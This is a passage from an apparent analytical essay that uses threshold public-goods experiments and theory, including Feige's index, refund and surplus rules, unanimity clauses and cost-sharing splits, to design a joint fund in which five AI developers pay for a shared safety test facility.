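| $200 million facility for two developers | 2 | 2 | 50% | 0.50 |

In the last row, each developer still pays $100 million for something worth $200 million to it. Only the number of rivals it has to trust has changed, and this raises p more than making the facility 2.5 times as valuable does. With five developers, a higher value can't raise p much further. Without a refund, p passes 0.5 only when the step return is above 16, and any one of them would build the facility alone at a much lower return.

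The index can't explain the result of the joint test by Cadsby, Croson and colleagues, because their players got a full refund (r = 1) and so risked nothing by contributing. With a full refund, the formula gives p = 1 for every project, which is wrong, and Feige limits it to smaller refunds, where p rises with r.

### Why the index is not a forecast

Feige describes the index as an approximation that should correlate with success rates, so a p of 0.16 doesn't mean that the facility has a 16 percent chance. Observed rates can be far higher. In *Donor Coordination in Project Funding* (Corazzini, Cotton and Valbonesi, 2014), fixed groups of four played 12 rounds without a refund. The basic game has a step return of about 2.5, which gives p = 0.26, but the groups reached the threshold in 80.6 percent of rounds. Experience can't explain most of the gap, since nine of the twelve groups succeeded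 in the first round.

Two of the formula's assumptions probably account for more of it. The index gives every level of confidence the same weight, but people may well expect others to contribute. It also assumes that one missing payment ruins the project, but any three members of these groups had enough tokens to reach the threshold without the fourth. Developers who can top up one another's payments would also have a better chance of success than p.

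A designer also can't simply scale the index up. Corazzini and colleagues note that Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), whose players also got no refund, saw success rates of only 15 to 31 percent. Even groups playing under identical rules often end up at opposite extremes. The index is useful for comparing two versions of the same fund, with the same companies and communication rules. Even then, the experiment by Czap and colleagues suggests that the version with the better ratio can do worse.

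### The number of developers

Feltovich and Grossman (2015), in *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?*, came close to testing the formula directly. Groups of two to fifteen people played a single round. Each person could give everything or nothing, every member had to give for the group to succeed, and nobody got a refund. They kept the step return the same for every group size, and larger groups succeeded less often, as the formula predicts. At a step return of 2, p falls from 0.50 for two members to 0.16 for five and 0.05 for fifteen.

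Feltovich and Grossman also let players make suggestions. In one version, every member chose a message such as "Everyone should choose X", and the group received one of these messages at random. Suggestions helped, but the benefit shrank sharply as groups grew, whether the group received one suggestion or all of them. *The effect of group size and cheap talk* (2013), their earlier experiment with groups of two to seven, also found that larger groups coordinated less often. They caution against applying results from small groups to large ones. A fund for five developers would be well within the sizes they tested, but one open to fifty AI companies would not.

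Adding a developer to a real project usually changes the step return, because the cost stays the same while more companies share it. With the facility's cost fixed at $500 million, the index behaves quite differently:

| Developers | Equal share | SR | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $167 million | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| 5 | $100 million | 2 | 0.16 |
| 6 | $83 million | 2.4 | 0.16 |
| 10 | $50 million | 4 | 0.14 |

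Going from three developers to five helps, because with only three, each pays $167 million and gains very little. Beyond five, each added company lowers the others' shares but is also one more that might back out, and these two effects roughly cancel. A sixth member is worth recruiting mainly if the facility can go ahead without it.

That distinction also explains an experiment that seems to contradict Feltovich and Grossman. Offerman and colleagues (1996) found that groups of seven did better than groups of five. Both sizes had the same threshold, so the groups of seven had at least two members to spare. With enough spare members, even very large groups can succeed. Feige describes a classroom experiment by Rose and colleagues (2002) in which 100 students played a single round with a full refund. The project needed 40 contributors, and 47 students contributed, although only 40 of them stood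 to gain.

### How much of the members' money the target takes

Five companies may view a $500 million target differently if they have $600 million between them for safety work than if they have $10 billion. In Feige's formula, wealth has no effect on p once the step return, the refund and the group size are fixed. Experiments have found that wealth does have effects, but the findings are inconsistent.

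Without refunds, groups usually succeed less often when the target takes a larger share of their members' money. In Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's experiment, groups succeeded 31 percent of the time when the target was 44 percent of their total money, 27 percent when it was 87 percent, and 15 percent when it was all of it. Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran (2010), in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, asked each player what they would give at every possible target. Success fell from 75 percent at the lowest target to 17 percent at the highest. In both experiments, raising T while v stayed the same also lowered the step return, so the results mix the two effects.

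In *The consequences of a refund in threshold public good games*, Cartwright and Stepanova (2015) avoided that problem by changing how much the players owned. Without a refund, groups still did worse when the target was large relative to their wealth, which the formula can't explain.

With a full refund, the pattern is less clear. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker found slightly more success at higher targets, in a very small sample. Cartwright and Alberti found that groups did worst when the target took a middling share of their wealth, though they describe their evidence on success rates as mixed. Feige links this U-shape to whether each member's contribution is pivotal. When the target takes nearly everything, each member can see that the group will fail without their money, and when it takes very little, a few members can reach it by themselves. In between, each member can more easily hope that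 someone else will pay.

Croson and Marks found no significant effect of relative target size when they pooled games with and without refunds, as one would expect if the effect differs between the two.

A target that would use up most of what the developers can spend looks risky if the fund keeps their money after a failure. The relevant amount is probably each company's budget for shared safety work, which an outsider can't work out from its total cash.

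Rauchdobler and colleagues compared games with and without a threshold and found that thresholds imposed from outside were "ineffective at best and often counterproductive". Open-ended alignment research has no natural threshold, so a designer who sets a minimum total for it should not expect the minimum itself to bring in more money.

### Several projects competing for the same money

The 80.6 percent success rate in the experiment by Corazzini and colleagues came from groups with a single project to fund. The researchers also ran the same game with four projects, each with its own threshold, to see what happens when donors have to choose. Each member had 55 tokens per round, and a project needed 132 of the group's 220 tokens, so the group could fund only one. A group succeeded if it reached any project's threshold.

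| Projects on offer | Success in the first round | Success over all 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | 75% | 80.6% |
| Four identical | 0% | 47.9% |
| Four identical, with one suggested at random | 58% | 63.2% |
| Four, with one better than the rest | 75% | 80.6% |
| Four, with one worse than the rest | 0% | 37.5% |

The players couldn't talk, so groups facing four identical projects had no way to agree on one at the start. If four people each pick one of four projects at random, the chance that they all pick the same one is 1 in 64. Many groups found a common project after a few rounds, but the early failures seem to have discouraged people. An equal share of the threshold was 33 tokens. Members gave an average of 28 per round, compared with 37 when there was only one project.

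When one of the four projects was clearly better, the problem disappeared completely, and people almost ignored the other three. Suggesting a project at random was less effective. The success rate was between the rates for one project and for four identical projects, and over the whole game it wasn't statistically different from either.

The last row is the most troubling for a field with many good ideas. One project differed from the other three. It was exactly as valuable as the project in the first row, and groups could have coordinated on it easily because it was unique. Instead they tried to fund the other three, which were slightly better but indistinguishable from one another. Members earned an average of 130 points per round, compared with 189 in groups offered only the single project. Someone who kept every token would have earned 110.

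More money doesn't fully solve this. In another version, each member had 220 tokens, enough to fund a project alone, though at a loss. These groups could afford all four projects in every round, but they funded at least one in 77 percent of rounds and all four in only 24 percent.

Suppose four organizations each ask the same five developers for a $500 million test facility, and each developer has enough money for only one share. If the developers choose independently and at random, the chance that all five choose the same proposal is 1 in 256. Real companies can call each other, so they should agree on a proposal much faster than the students in the experiment, who did not talk. But companies may disagree about which proposal is best, whereas everyone in the experiment valued the projects equally.

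The organizations could improve their chances by taking turns to raise money, or by merging similar proposals before asking for any. An independent comparison of the proposals could also help if it found one clearly better than the rest. If it found three equally good proposals and a slightly weaker fourth, it would help for the developers to agree on one of the three before any of them paid.

Another option is to give the money to an intermediary that chooses a project for everyone. Corazzini, Cotton and Reggiani (2019), in *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, found that this raised the success rate only when the rules committed the intermediary to pass the money on to the projects. Without that commitment, the success rate was lower than with no intermediary.

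In *Coordinating Donations via an Intermediary*, Abraham, Corazzini and colleagues (2023) tested looser commitments, with one of the donors acting as intermediary. Requiring the intermediary to pass at least 80 percent of donations to the projects increased contributions and success, while a 20 percent requirement did no better than no requirement. The benefit of the 80 percent rule disappeared when the intermediary had to pay an overhead cost, even a tiny one, before the fundraising began. Overhead did damage even when the intermediary had to pass on every token. Abraham and colleagues suggest that donors trusted the intermediary less because the cost had left it worse off than they were.

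A joint safety fund run by one of the five developers would resemble this setup. The experiments suggest binding that developer by contract to spend nearly all the money on the chosen project. They also suggest splitting the fund's running costs among all five from the start, so that the developer in charge has no losses of its own to recover, although neither experiment tested splitting the costs.

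## Deciding who must join and how to split the cost

The fund's founding agreement has to state how many of the five developers must sign before it binds any of them, and what each signer then pays. The two choices affect each other because a cost split that drives one developer away causes the fund to fail if all five must sign, but the fund may survive if only four are needed.

### All five developers, or only some

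A minimum-participation clause makes an agreement take effect only once a set number of members, m, have joined. Suppose the developers who sign the test facility agreement share the $500 million equally, and nobody owes anything if fewer than m sign. The lowest workable m is three, because two signers would each pay $250 million for a facility worth $200 million to each of them.

| Signatures required (m) | Gain to each signer if exactly m sign | Gain to a developer that stays out while m others sign | A developer stays out if it thinks each rival will sign with a probability above | Chance of enough signatures if all five sign with that probability |
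|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $33 million | $200 million | 27% | 13% |
| 4 | $75 million | $200 million | 75% | 63% |
| 5 | $100 million | Impossible | It never gains by staying out | 100% |

When m = 4, a developer gains $75 million by signing if exactly three others sign, since it is then pivotal, and loses $100 million by signing if all four others sign. If each rival signs with probability q, signing is better than not signing when 4q³(1 − q) × 75 > q⁴ × 100, which means q is below 75 percent. At exactly 75 percent, signing and not signing are equally good, so it is an equilibrium for all five developers to sign with that probability.

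In other equilibria, four developers sign and one doesn't, but every developer would like to be the one that stays out. They could decide who stays out by talking, as groups in some experiments have.

Requiring all five signatures prevents free-riding, but it also lets any developer veto the agreement for reasons unrelated to the money, such as legal advice. If each developer has a 5 percent chance of refusing on such grounds, all five sign 77 percent of the time. This falls to 59 percent if the chance is 10 percent, and to 33 percent if it is 20 percent. The four-signature rule is met 63 percent of the time in all three cases, because willing developers sign more readily when they expect some rivals to refuse. Requiring all five is therefore better only if each developer's chance of refusing for such reasons is below about 9 percent. The 9 percent figure assumes the developers choose independently,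 which real companies might not.

A developer can also use its veto to bargain. It could refuse to sign unless it pays nothing, knowing that the other four would rather cover its share than lose the facility. For the same reason, the unanimity rule may not be believable. If one developer refuses, the other four have a strong reason to replace the agreement with one that excludes it, and a developer that expects this will refuse.

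In *Full agreement and the provision of threshold public goods*, Alberti and Cartwright (2016) point out that a unanimity rule has force among residents of an apartment building, who can't alter it without their neighbors' consent. Europe, however, can cut its emissions even if the United States won't. Four AI developers could likewise build a test facility without the fifth, unless the project needs something that only the fifth can supply.

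### An experiment with a unanimity rule

Alberti and Cartwright tested unanimity with students at the University of Kent, in a game with the same proportions as the test facility. Groups of five needed 125 tokens to fund a good worth 50 tokens to each member. At $4 million a token, the good would cost $500 million and be worth $200 million to each member. Members got their tokens back if the group failed to fund the good.

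Each member wrote down how much each of the five should pay. Under the full-agreement rule, the group got the good only if all five lists were identical and each totaled at least 125. Under the ordinary rule, members also wrote lists, but only the amount each member listed for themselves counted. Groups played ten rounds at each of three levels of inequality, always in the same order.

| Members' tokens | Success under the ordinary rule, first and last five rounds | Success under full agreement, first and last five rounds |
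|---|---|---|
| 55 each | 73%, then 53% | 17%, then 53% |
| Three with 45, two with 70 | 50%, then 53% | 22%, then 67% |
| Three with 25, two with 100 | 33%, then 28% | 37%, then 73% |

Over all rounds, the two rules did about equally well, though full agreement started badly and improved. About half of the full-agreement groups succeeded in every round after their first success, compared with 6 of 51 groups under the ordinary rule. In further sessions, where members didn't know who had how many tokens, full agreement's advantage in the last five rounds was much smaller, at 87 percent against 80 percent. Those sessions had only five or six groups per rule.

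The early failures happened mostly because group members' lists didn't match, not because they offered too little. When everyone had 55 tokens, full-agreement groups offered 163 on average, though they needed only 125. Developers could exchange drafts until their lists matched before anyone paid, so the students' early rounds may be more like failed drafts than failed funds. A fund that held a single vote without first circulating a draft would be in the same position as the students in their first round, when almost no group succeeded.

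Feige, Ehrhart and Krämer (2014) also found an advantage for unanimity in *Voting on contributions to a threshold public goods game*. In their game with an uncertain threshold, a binding unanimous vote raised significantly more than separate voluntary payments.

A signed commitment is less reliable if the signer can still decide not to pay. Alberti and Cartwright report that in a coalition experiment by McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2011), *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, around 30 percent of participants broke a commitment to contribute even though they risked a fine. If five developers each had an independent 30 percent chance of defaulting, all five would pay only 17 percent of the time. The clause should therefore count money received in a joint account rather than signatures.

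### Why equal shares are easy to find, and when they aren't

A focal point is an option that people choose because it stands out and they expect others to notice it too. Five identical developers can split the cost equally in only one way, at $100 million each, but there are five ways to give one of them a discount. Suppose one developer chooses itself for the discount, and each of the others chooses one of its four rivals at random. The chance that all four choose the first developer is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256.

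Alberti and Cartwright turn this into a theorem. They look for a recommendation so good that if anyone departs from it, every member expects to end up worse off. The ordinary threshold game has none, which may be why groups there keep drifting from one split to another. Under full agreement the equal split qualifies, provided that members can't tell one another apart and that

1/SR < 1 − (1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹

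The test facility easily meets this condition, since 0.5 < 0.996. The other proviso is the problem, because AI companies know one another by name and know roughly who is rich. For them, "the richest pays double" is as clear an instruction as "everyone pays the same".

The students didn't behave quite as that reasoning suggests. Even when they could see who had 25 tokens and who had 100, nearly all the groups that reached full agreement settled on contributing 25 each. The three poorer members gave everything they had and ended the round with 50 tokens each, while the two richer members ended with 125 each. The poorer members mostly accepted this split, although they could have vetoed it.

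The wording of the question may affect how members split the cost as much as who is rich. Alberti and Cartwright show that if members state a percentage of their endowment instead of an amount, their theorem selects the outcome in which everyone gives the same percentage. Wang and colleagues ran threshold games with pairs who could reach the threshold if each player gave half their endowment, and the most common outcome was that both did. Asking developers to pledge a percentage of annual revenue would probably lead to a different split from asking them for a dollar amount.

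### What inequality does to success

When group members are unequal, there are several defensible ways to split the cost. In *The Role of Fairness Ideals in Coordination Failure and Success*, Baranski, Reuben and Riedl (2025) asked 188 participants in New York what they considered fair before they played. Each participant acted as a neutral arbitrator and set the payments for another group, with real money at stake for that group. Groups of four had to contribute 60 points to fund the good, with no refund if they fell short. In some groups all members were equal, in others two members had twice as much money as the other two, and in others two members gained twice as much from the good.

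In the equal groups, 93 percent chose 15 points each. In the unequal groups, nearly everyone still wanted the good funded, but most chose one of three splits: 15 points from each member, 20 from each better-off member and 10 from each of the others, or 30 from each better-off member and nothing from the others. Self-interest explains part of the disagreement. Poorer members thought the poorer pair should pay 22 percent of the total, while richer members thought it should pay 34 percent. But most of the disagreement was among people in the same position. Once play began, equal groups were better at sustaining success, and payments that matched one of the three fair splits lasted longer than other successful combinations.

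This disagreement seems to hurt groups mainly when members don't get their money back after a failed attempt. In an experiment without refunds by Bernard and colleagues, which Feige reviews, equal groups succeeded 78 percent of the time, and two kinds of unequal group succeeded 55 and 53 percent of the time. With a refund, Croson and Marks (2001), in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, found success rates of 55.2 percent for equal groups and 48 percent for unequal ones, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The other studies in Feige's review follow the same pattern, with unequal groups doing clearly worse without a refund and little or no worse with one. This is plausibly because a failed attempt at one split costs nothing when the money is refunded, so the group can try another.

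Wang and colleagues, whose players got no refund, also found that groups were less successful when members had different endowments. Success did not fall when members had the same endowment and differed only in how much each token they gave counted towards the threshold.

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied inequality that came from past payments. They used the six-person climate game described earlier, with a 50 percent risk of loss. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds, after which everyone in equal groups had paid €6, while in unequal groups three members had paid €12 and three had paid nothing. Five of ten equal groups reached the target, against two of ten unequal groups, though with so few groups that gap could be chance. When members could announce their plans, the gap narrowed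 to seven equal groups against six unequal ones.

In the unequal groups that succeeded, the richer members, who had started by paying nothing, made up the difference, and everyone ended up giving about €20. In the unequal groups that failed, richer members gave €12.83 on average and poorer members €18.17. The richer members of successful groups were already giving more in the first free round, averaging €3.17 compared with €2.06 in failing groups. When asked afterwards whether richer members should have given more, 90 percent of the poorer members and 62 percent of the richer ones agreed.

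A developer that has already spent $40 million on evaluation tools its rivals use for free is in the same position as those poorer players. It may well expect credit for that money, and the fund would do better to decide this before asking for pledges than to argue about it afterwards.

### One developer that gains more than the rest

Now suppose the test facility is worth $400 million to developer A and $150 million to each of B, C, D and E. The total is still $1 billion and the step return is still 2. If all five must pay and there is no refund, a developer that gains v and pays a share s does better by paying only if its confidence that each rival will pay is above (s/v)^(1/4).

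| Split | A pays (net gain) | Each of B to E pays (net gain) | Confidence A needs | Confidence B to E need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sums | $100 million (+$300 million) | $100 million (+$50 million) | 71% | 90% |
| In proportion to benefit | $200 million (+$200 million) | $75 million (+$75 million) | 84% | 84% |
| Equal net gains | $300 million (+$100 million) | $50 million (+$100 million) | 93% | 76% |
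| A pays nearly everything | $450 million (−$50 million) | $12.5 million (+$137.5 million) | A refuses | 54% |

The first three splits leave every developer better off, so any argument over them would be about fairness. When there is no refund, splitting in proportion to benefit has a practical advantage. It makes s/v the same for everyone, and any other split raises it for at least one developer. Proportional splitting therefore minimizes the highest confidence any developer needs that the others will contribute.

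Splitting the cost by company size can fail because a developer's share may exceed what it will pay. B to E each refuse to pay more than 30 percent of the cost, and A refuses to pay more than 80 percent. If B earns 40 percent of the five companies' combined revenue, a split by revenue would make it pay $200 million for something worth $150 million to it. A split by computing power fails in the same way if A owns 85 percent of the five companies' computing power. A cap on each developer's share would prevent this, but the others would have to cover the difference.

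An auditor can check revenue and computing power, but only A knows what the facility is worth to A. If A claimed a benefit of $150 million and the others believed it, A's proportional share would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Marks and Croson (1996), in *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, found that groups succeeded about as often when members had limited information about what the good was worth to others. That is reassuring about the fund's chances, but the players in that experiment weren't paying according to benefits they had reported themselves.

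A designer can also recommend a split. When Croson and Marks did so, success in unequal groups rose from 48 to 57 percent, about the level of equal groups, while equal groups gained little. According to Alberti and Cartwright, the recommendation was equal shares, and most players didn't follow it exactly. Apparently a recommendation can help even when people only use it as a starting point. The experiment gives no reason to think that equal sums would work better than a proportional split for A to E.

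### Counting weight instead of heads

When developers are unequal, a clause that only counts signatures can commit signers to pay more than the agreement is worth to them. If any three signatures are enough, B, C and D could trigger an agreement that costs them $500 million and is worth $450 million to them. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only after 55 countries ratified it, including industrialized countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The test facility's clause could similarly require signers who together value the facility at more than $500 million.

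The split then determines how many developers can refuse without the fund failing. With equal shares, only one can. If D and E both refuse, the other three would owe $167 million each, which is more than either B or C would gain. With shares in proportion to benefit, A would pay $286 million and B and C $107 million each, and all three would still come out ahead. Even A and B could cover the cost alone, paying $364 million and $136 million. But if A refuses, the other four must all contribute. When the fund can go ahead without some developers, they again have an incentive to free-ride. Rivalry would add to that incentive, since a developer that stayed out would also gain ground on those that paid.

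Depending on A has another drawback. In the experiment in Corazzini, Cotton and colleagues' *Pro-Rich and Progressive*, groups choosing among several threshold goods tended to fund the one their wealthiest member preferred. If A is also the richest developer, the others might pay for a facility designed around A's models. That facility would be worth less than $150 million to each of them, so they should settle the design before they agree on how to split the cost.

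## Choosing what happens to the money if the target is missed or exceeded

The five developers might pledge a total of $430 million or $560 million for a test facility that costs $500 million. The fund's rules should state in advance what happens to the money in each case, because developers will consider those rules when deciding how much to pledge.

### What a full refund changes

With a full refund, a member who starts with e and pledges c ends up with e − c + v if the group reaches the target and keeps e if it doesn't.

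A full refund removes a developer's fear of losing its money if its rivals don't pay. When all five equal shares were required and there was no refund, a developer had to be about 84 percent sure that each rival would pay before paying was worthwhile. With a full refund, its expected gain from paying is positive even if it is only 1 percent sure that each rival will pay.

Nobody paying is still an equilibrium, but only a weak one. In a strict equilibrium, anyone who changes their choice ends up worse off. Here, a developer that pledges $100 million while the other four pledge nothing gets its money back, so it is no worse off.

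A refund also creates new equilibria in which the group fails. *Predicting Efficiency in Threshold Public Good Games* (Alberti, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2021) explains that members can now pledge substantial sums and still fall short, with none of them able to gain by changing its pledge alone. If each of the five developers pledges $50 million, a developer acting alone would have to raise its pledge to $300 million to reach the target, and the facility is worth less to it than that. A developer could even pledge generously to a fund it expected to fail and get good publicity without spending anything.

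A refund doesn't remove greed as a reason to hold back. Suppose a developer is sure that the other four will pledge a total of either $400 million or $500 million. If it pledges $100 million, it gains $100 million either way. If it pledges nothing, it gains $200 million when the others pledge $500 million and nothing when they pledge $400 million. It should hold back if it thinks $500 million is more likely. The refund doesn't affect this choice, because the fund can't fail if the developer pledges.

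### A theorem that predicts success every time

Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that a full refund can be enough to overcome free-riding. In their model, people simultaneously pledge money towards a streetlight. A collector builds it if the pledges cover the cost and otherwise returns everyone's money. When the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the pledges add up to exactly its cost, and nobody pays more than the light is worth to them. The theorem doesn't predict how much each person pays, because any split that meets those conditions can be an equilibrium.

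To get this result, Bagnoli and Lipman exclude equilibria that depend on implausible behavior. They assume that nobody pledges more than the light is worth to them, and that each person's choice must still make sense if there is a tiny chance that the others make mistakes. The equilibrium where nobody pledges fails the second condition. Suppose each of the five developers intends to pledge nothing but might pledge up to $200 million by mistake. Two rivals could mistakenly pledge as much as $400 million between them, and a third developer's pledge of $150 million could complete the funding. That developer would regret its pledge only if the facility could have gone ahead without it, which would take at least three mistakes. Three mistakes are much less likely than two, so the developer does better by pledging.

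The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else. Bagnoli and Lipman call this a very strong assumption. Without it, people may pledge too little, because they accept a lower chance of success in return for a smaller payment. A little uncertainty does little harm to the result, but AI companies may know very little about what a test facility is worth to their rivals.

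The good must also come in a single size, which matters if the designer wants a fallback plan. Suppose the fund promises to build a smaller $400 million facility, worth $180 million to each developer, if pledges don't reach $500 million. Once all five developers have pledged $100 million, any one of them could withdraw and save $100 million while losing only $20 million in value. They all have this incentive, so the fund would never raise enough for the full version. Bagnoli and Lipman describe the same problem using the example of a second streetlight, and propose a separate round of pledges for each level. A fund with a refund should therefore avoid promising a cheaper version to developers who are still deciding whether to pay for the full one.

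In an early test, Bagnoli and McKee (1991) offered full refunds to two groups of five and two groups of ten. According to Feige, all four groups were funding the good at exactly its cost by the final round. Later groups did worse, and Alberti and colleagues put the usual success rate at 30 to 70 percent in experiments where people can choose how much to give. Refunds remove the risk of loss, but they evidently don't settle how much each person should pay.

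### What refunds did in experiments

The two experiments that separated fear from greed gave conflicting results on whether removing fear helps, and they also differed in length. Participants in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues made a single all-or-nothing decision, while the groups studied by Rapoport and Eshed-Levy played many times.

In both experiments, groups did best under the fair-share rule, which makes everyone pay once enough members have volunteered. But *Efficiency in a forced contribution threshold public good game* (Cartwright and Stepanova, 2017) varied the group size and the reward and found that this rule doesn't guarantee success either. Fear can still stop members from volunteering, because they lose money if too few others volunteer. Combining the rule with a full refund would remove both motives for not contributing and make the pledge close to a binding vote. The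 developers would need a contract or a law that could make a reluctant company pay.

Repetition may explain part of the disagreement over refunds, since a refund can stop a group from giving up after an early failure. In Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker's 1989 experiment, the same people played together repeatedly. Feige reports that some groups with no refund or a half refund ended up contributing nothing, while no group with a full refund did. Groups with a full refund also succeeded significantly more often. The experiment had only about six groups for each combination of target and refund.

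Alberti and colleagues explain such collapses by assuming that people move towards whatever would have paid best in the previous round. Suppose each of the five developers pays $60 million, or $300 million in total. To fill the gap, any one of them would have had to pay more in total than the facility is worth to it. Without a refund, each would therefore have done better by paying nothing, and each is likely to pay less next time. If they had paid $90 million each, any of them could have profited by adding the missing $50 million, so they are likely to pay more. The dividing line is $75 million each. A full refund removes the reason to pay less when payments are below that line, because nobody has lost anything, and keeps the reason to pay more when they are above it.

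*Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods*, an experiment by Rauchdobler and colleagues, shows that refunds can matter even without repetition. Groups of three played without feedback between decisions. Each member had 20 points, and the group had to contribute at least 21, 39 or 57 of its 60 points. If the group met the threshold, every member earned half a point for each point the group contributed, so the group's total benefit was always 1.5 times its contribution. There were 11 or 12 groups at each refund rate.

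| Target | Success with no refund | Success with a half refund | Success with a full refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points | 75% | 73% | 82% |
| 39 points | 58% | 55% | 82% |
| 57 points | 17% | 27% | 55% |

The refund made little difference at the lowest target. At the highest, where members had to give almost everything they had, 6 of 11 groups reached the target with a full refund, compared with 2 of 12 with none. With so few groups, the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

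Other participants voted on which target to adopt. The target of 21 points beat every alternative when there was no refund or a half refund, but the target of 57 did when there was a full refund. If the developers choose the size of their own project, a full refund may therefore lead them to choose a larger one.

Cartwright and Stepanova's 2015 refund experiment also found that a refund helped only when members had little money relative to the target. They argue that a refund can raise the success rate only if many groups would otherwise drift towards giving nothing. In the experiment in *No Refund, No Problem* (2025), contributions brought some return below the threshold and a higher return above it. Almost every group reached the threshold, and automatic refunds raised contributions only slightly. Groups did relatively poorly when people chose afterwards whether to have a refund, which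 is a reason to write an automatic refund into the fund's rules.

How much a refund would help the test facility therefore depends on the developers' budgets. If the five have $600 million between them for shared safety work, the $500 million target resembles the hardest one in the table, and a full refund could make a large difference. If they have $10 billion, the experiments suggest that a refund would add little. Offering a refund would also cost little, as long as the fund hasn't spent the money.

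### Why a half refund may do little

A fund that spends some of its money before it reaches the target can offer only a partial refund. Feige's index estimates how much this matters. With five developers and a step return of 2, the formula from the earlier discussion of targets gives:

| Share of the money refunded | Loss to a developer that paid $100 million | Confidence needed in each other developer | p |
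|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | 84% | 0.16 |
| 50% | $50 million | 76% | 0.24 |
| 90% | $10 million | 55% | 0.45 |
| 99% | $1 million | 32% | 0.68 |

Cutting the possible loss from $100 million to $50 million raises the index by only 0.08, while cutting it from $10 million to $1 million raises it by 0.23. This is because all four rivals have to pay. With a half refund, a developer needs a one-in-three chance that they all will, which requires 76 percent confidence in each of them.

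The experiments fit this pattern. In Rauchdobler and colleagues' experiment, groups met their target 50 percent of the time with no refund, 52 percent with a half refund and 73 percent with a full one, averaged over the three targets. At the highest target, members gave an average of 14.5 points with no refund, 14.2 with a half refund and 18.4 with a full one. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker also saw no improvement from a half refund, although Feige notes that only two of their groups had one. Both experiments had too few groups to rule out a modest benefit from a half refund.

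A half refund did reduce the losses from failure. At the highest target, members ended up with 18.2 points on average, compared with 7.9 without a refund. But they had started with 20, so the average member would still have done better if nobody had given anything.

The designer should therefore try to make even the last few million dollars refundable. If the fund needs $50 million for architects and lawyers before it can set a final target, it would do better to raise that sum separately, as a small project with no refund, than to take it out of the $500 million. Each developer would then risk $10 million in the first stage and could get its whole second-stage contribution back if the target is missed.

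### What a safety fund cannot give back

In the laboratory, contributions are tokens, and an experimenter can return all of them. A safety fund can do the same with cash by holding it in escrow, where a neutral party keeps the money and releases it only when the target is met. But developers may also contribute staff, information or time, which a fund can't return.

Suppose each developer's $100 million share consists of $70 million in cash and $30 million worth of engineers' time, and the engineers finish their work before the fundraising deadline. If the fund fails, a "full refund" returns only the cash, or 70 percent of the share, and each developer must be 69 percent sure of each other developer's contribution before contributing itself. A developer can lose money even if its whole share is in cash and is refunded. If it could have earned 5 percent on its $100 million, it loses $5 million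 when the money sits in escrow for a year without interest, which raises the confidence it needs from almost nothing to 47 percent.

Information is even harder to refund. If a developer shows its rivals how it tests models for dangerous abilities, they keep that knowledge even if the fund collapses. The disclosure may still do some good, since the rivals can use the methods to make their own models safer. But the developer has given its competitors something valuable and received nothing in return, which could hurt it more than losing the same value in cash.

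Delay is the hardest contribution to refund. A developer that holds back a model for three months of testing at a joint facility cannot get that time back, and may meanwhile lose customers to a rival that kept to its own schedule.

Feige considers what happens when people get a full refund but still lose a small amount, such as a transaction cost. However small the loss, paying nothing becomes a strict equilibrium again. Feige thinks the loss could also help, because it eliminates the many weak equilibria in which people pledge too little to reach the target. A modest non-refundable fee might likewise discourage developers from pledging for publicity to a fund they expect to fail. Feige's argument is theoretical, and judging by the index, the fee would have to be very small.

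Developers can avoid much of the problem by putting cash into escrow first, and sending engineers, disclosing methods and accepting delays only after the cash has reached the target. A developer whose main contribution is a testing method could leave a sealed copy with the escrow agent, which would return it unopened if the fund failed. The agent might need an expert to confirm that the file contains what the developer promised, and the expert would have to keep it secret.

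The developers can't set the target until their engineers have agreed on a design and they have a cost study of it. No refund can remove the risk from this early work, so it should be cheap enough that each developer would accept losing what it spends.

### What to do with a surplus

Pledges can also exceed the target, especially if developers add a little extra in case someone else falls short. In *Alternative rebate rules in the provision of a threshold public good*, Marks and Croson (1998) compared three rules for the surplus. The collector could keep it, return it in proportion to what each person gave, or use it to benefit the whole group. Everyone got a full refund if the group missed the target.

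The rules affect how much it costs a developer to pledge extra. Suppose a developer expects each of its four rivals to pledge $100 million but fears that together they might fall $10 million short, so it considers pledging $110 million itself. If the others pay in full, the fund has a surplus of $10 million.

| Rule for the surplus | What the developer gets back | Net cost of the extra $10 million | Chance of a shortfall that justifies it |
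|---|---|---|---|
| The fund keeps it | Nothing | $10 million | Above 10% |
| Returned in proportion to pledges | $2.2 million in cash | $7.8 million | Above 8% |
| Spent on better equipment | $4 million in benefits | $6 million | Above 6% |

The last row assumes that each surplus dollar is worth 40 cents to every developer, as in the linear version of the facility. The last column compares the net cost with the $90 million the developer would gain if its extra money kept the project from failing.

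On this reasoning, people should give more if the fund returns or spends the surplus than if it keeps it. Marks and Croson's results support only half of that prediction. According to Feige, contributions and success rates were significantly higher when the surplus was put to further use. When people got it back in proportion to their contributions, groups succeeded less often on average than when the collector kept it. Feige suggests that a rebate may give people less reason to stick to an exact, obvious share. In theory, the choice should hardly matter, because Bagnoli and Lipman show that their theorem holds under any rebate rule in which pledging another dollar never increases a person's rebate by more than a dollar.

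The safest choice for the test facility is probably to name in advance a further use for any surplus, one that all five developers want. But total contributions varied more in the experiment when people could expect something back from a surplus, and that variation makes a budget harder to plan. Further use also benefits developers that paid nothing, while a proportional rebate goes only to those that paid.

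The fund could avoid the second drawback by crediting each developer's part of the surplus against that developer's own future bills, since the facility will have running costs every year after it opens. A developer that paid too much would recover most of the extra, and one that paid nothing would get no credit. Unused credit would also give a developer a reason to stay in the fund for another year. None of these experiments tested such a rule, and it would work only if developers expected the facility to stay open long enough for them to use the credit.

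## Paying those who pledged if the fund fails

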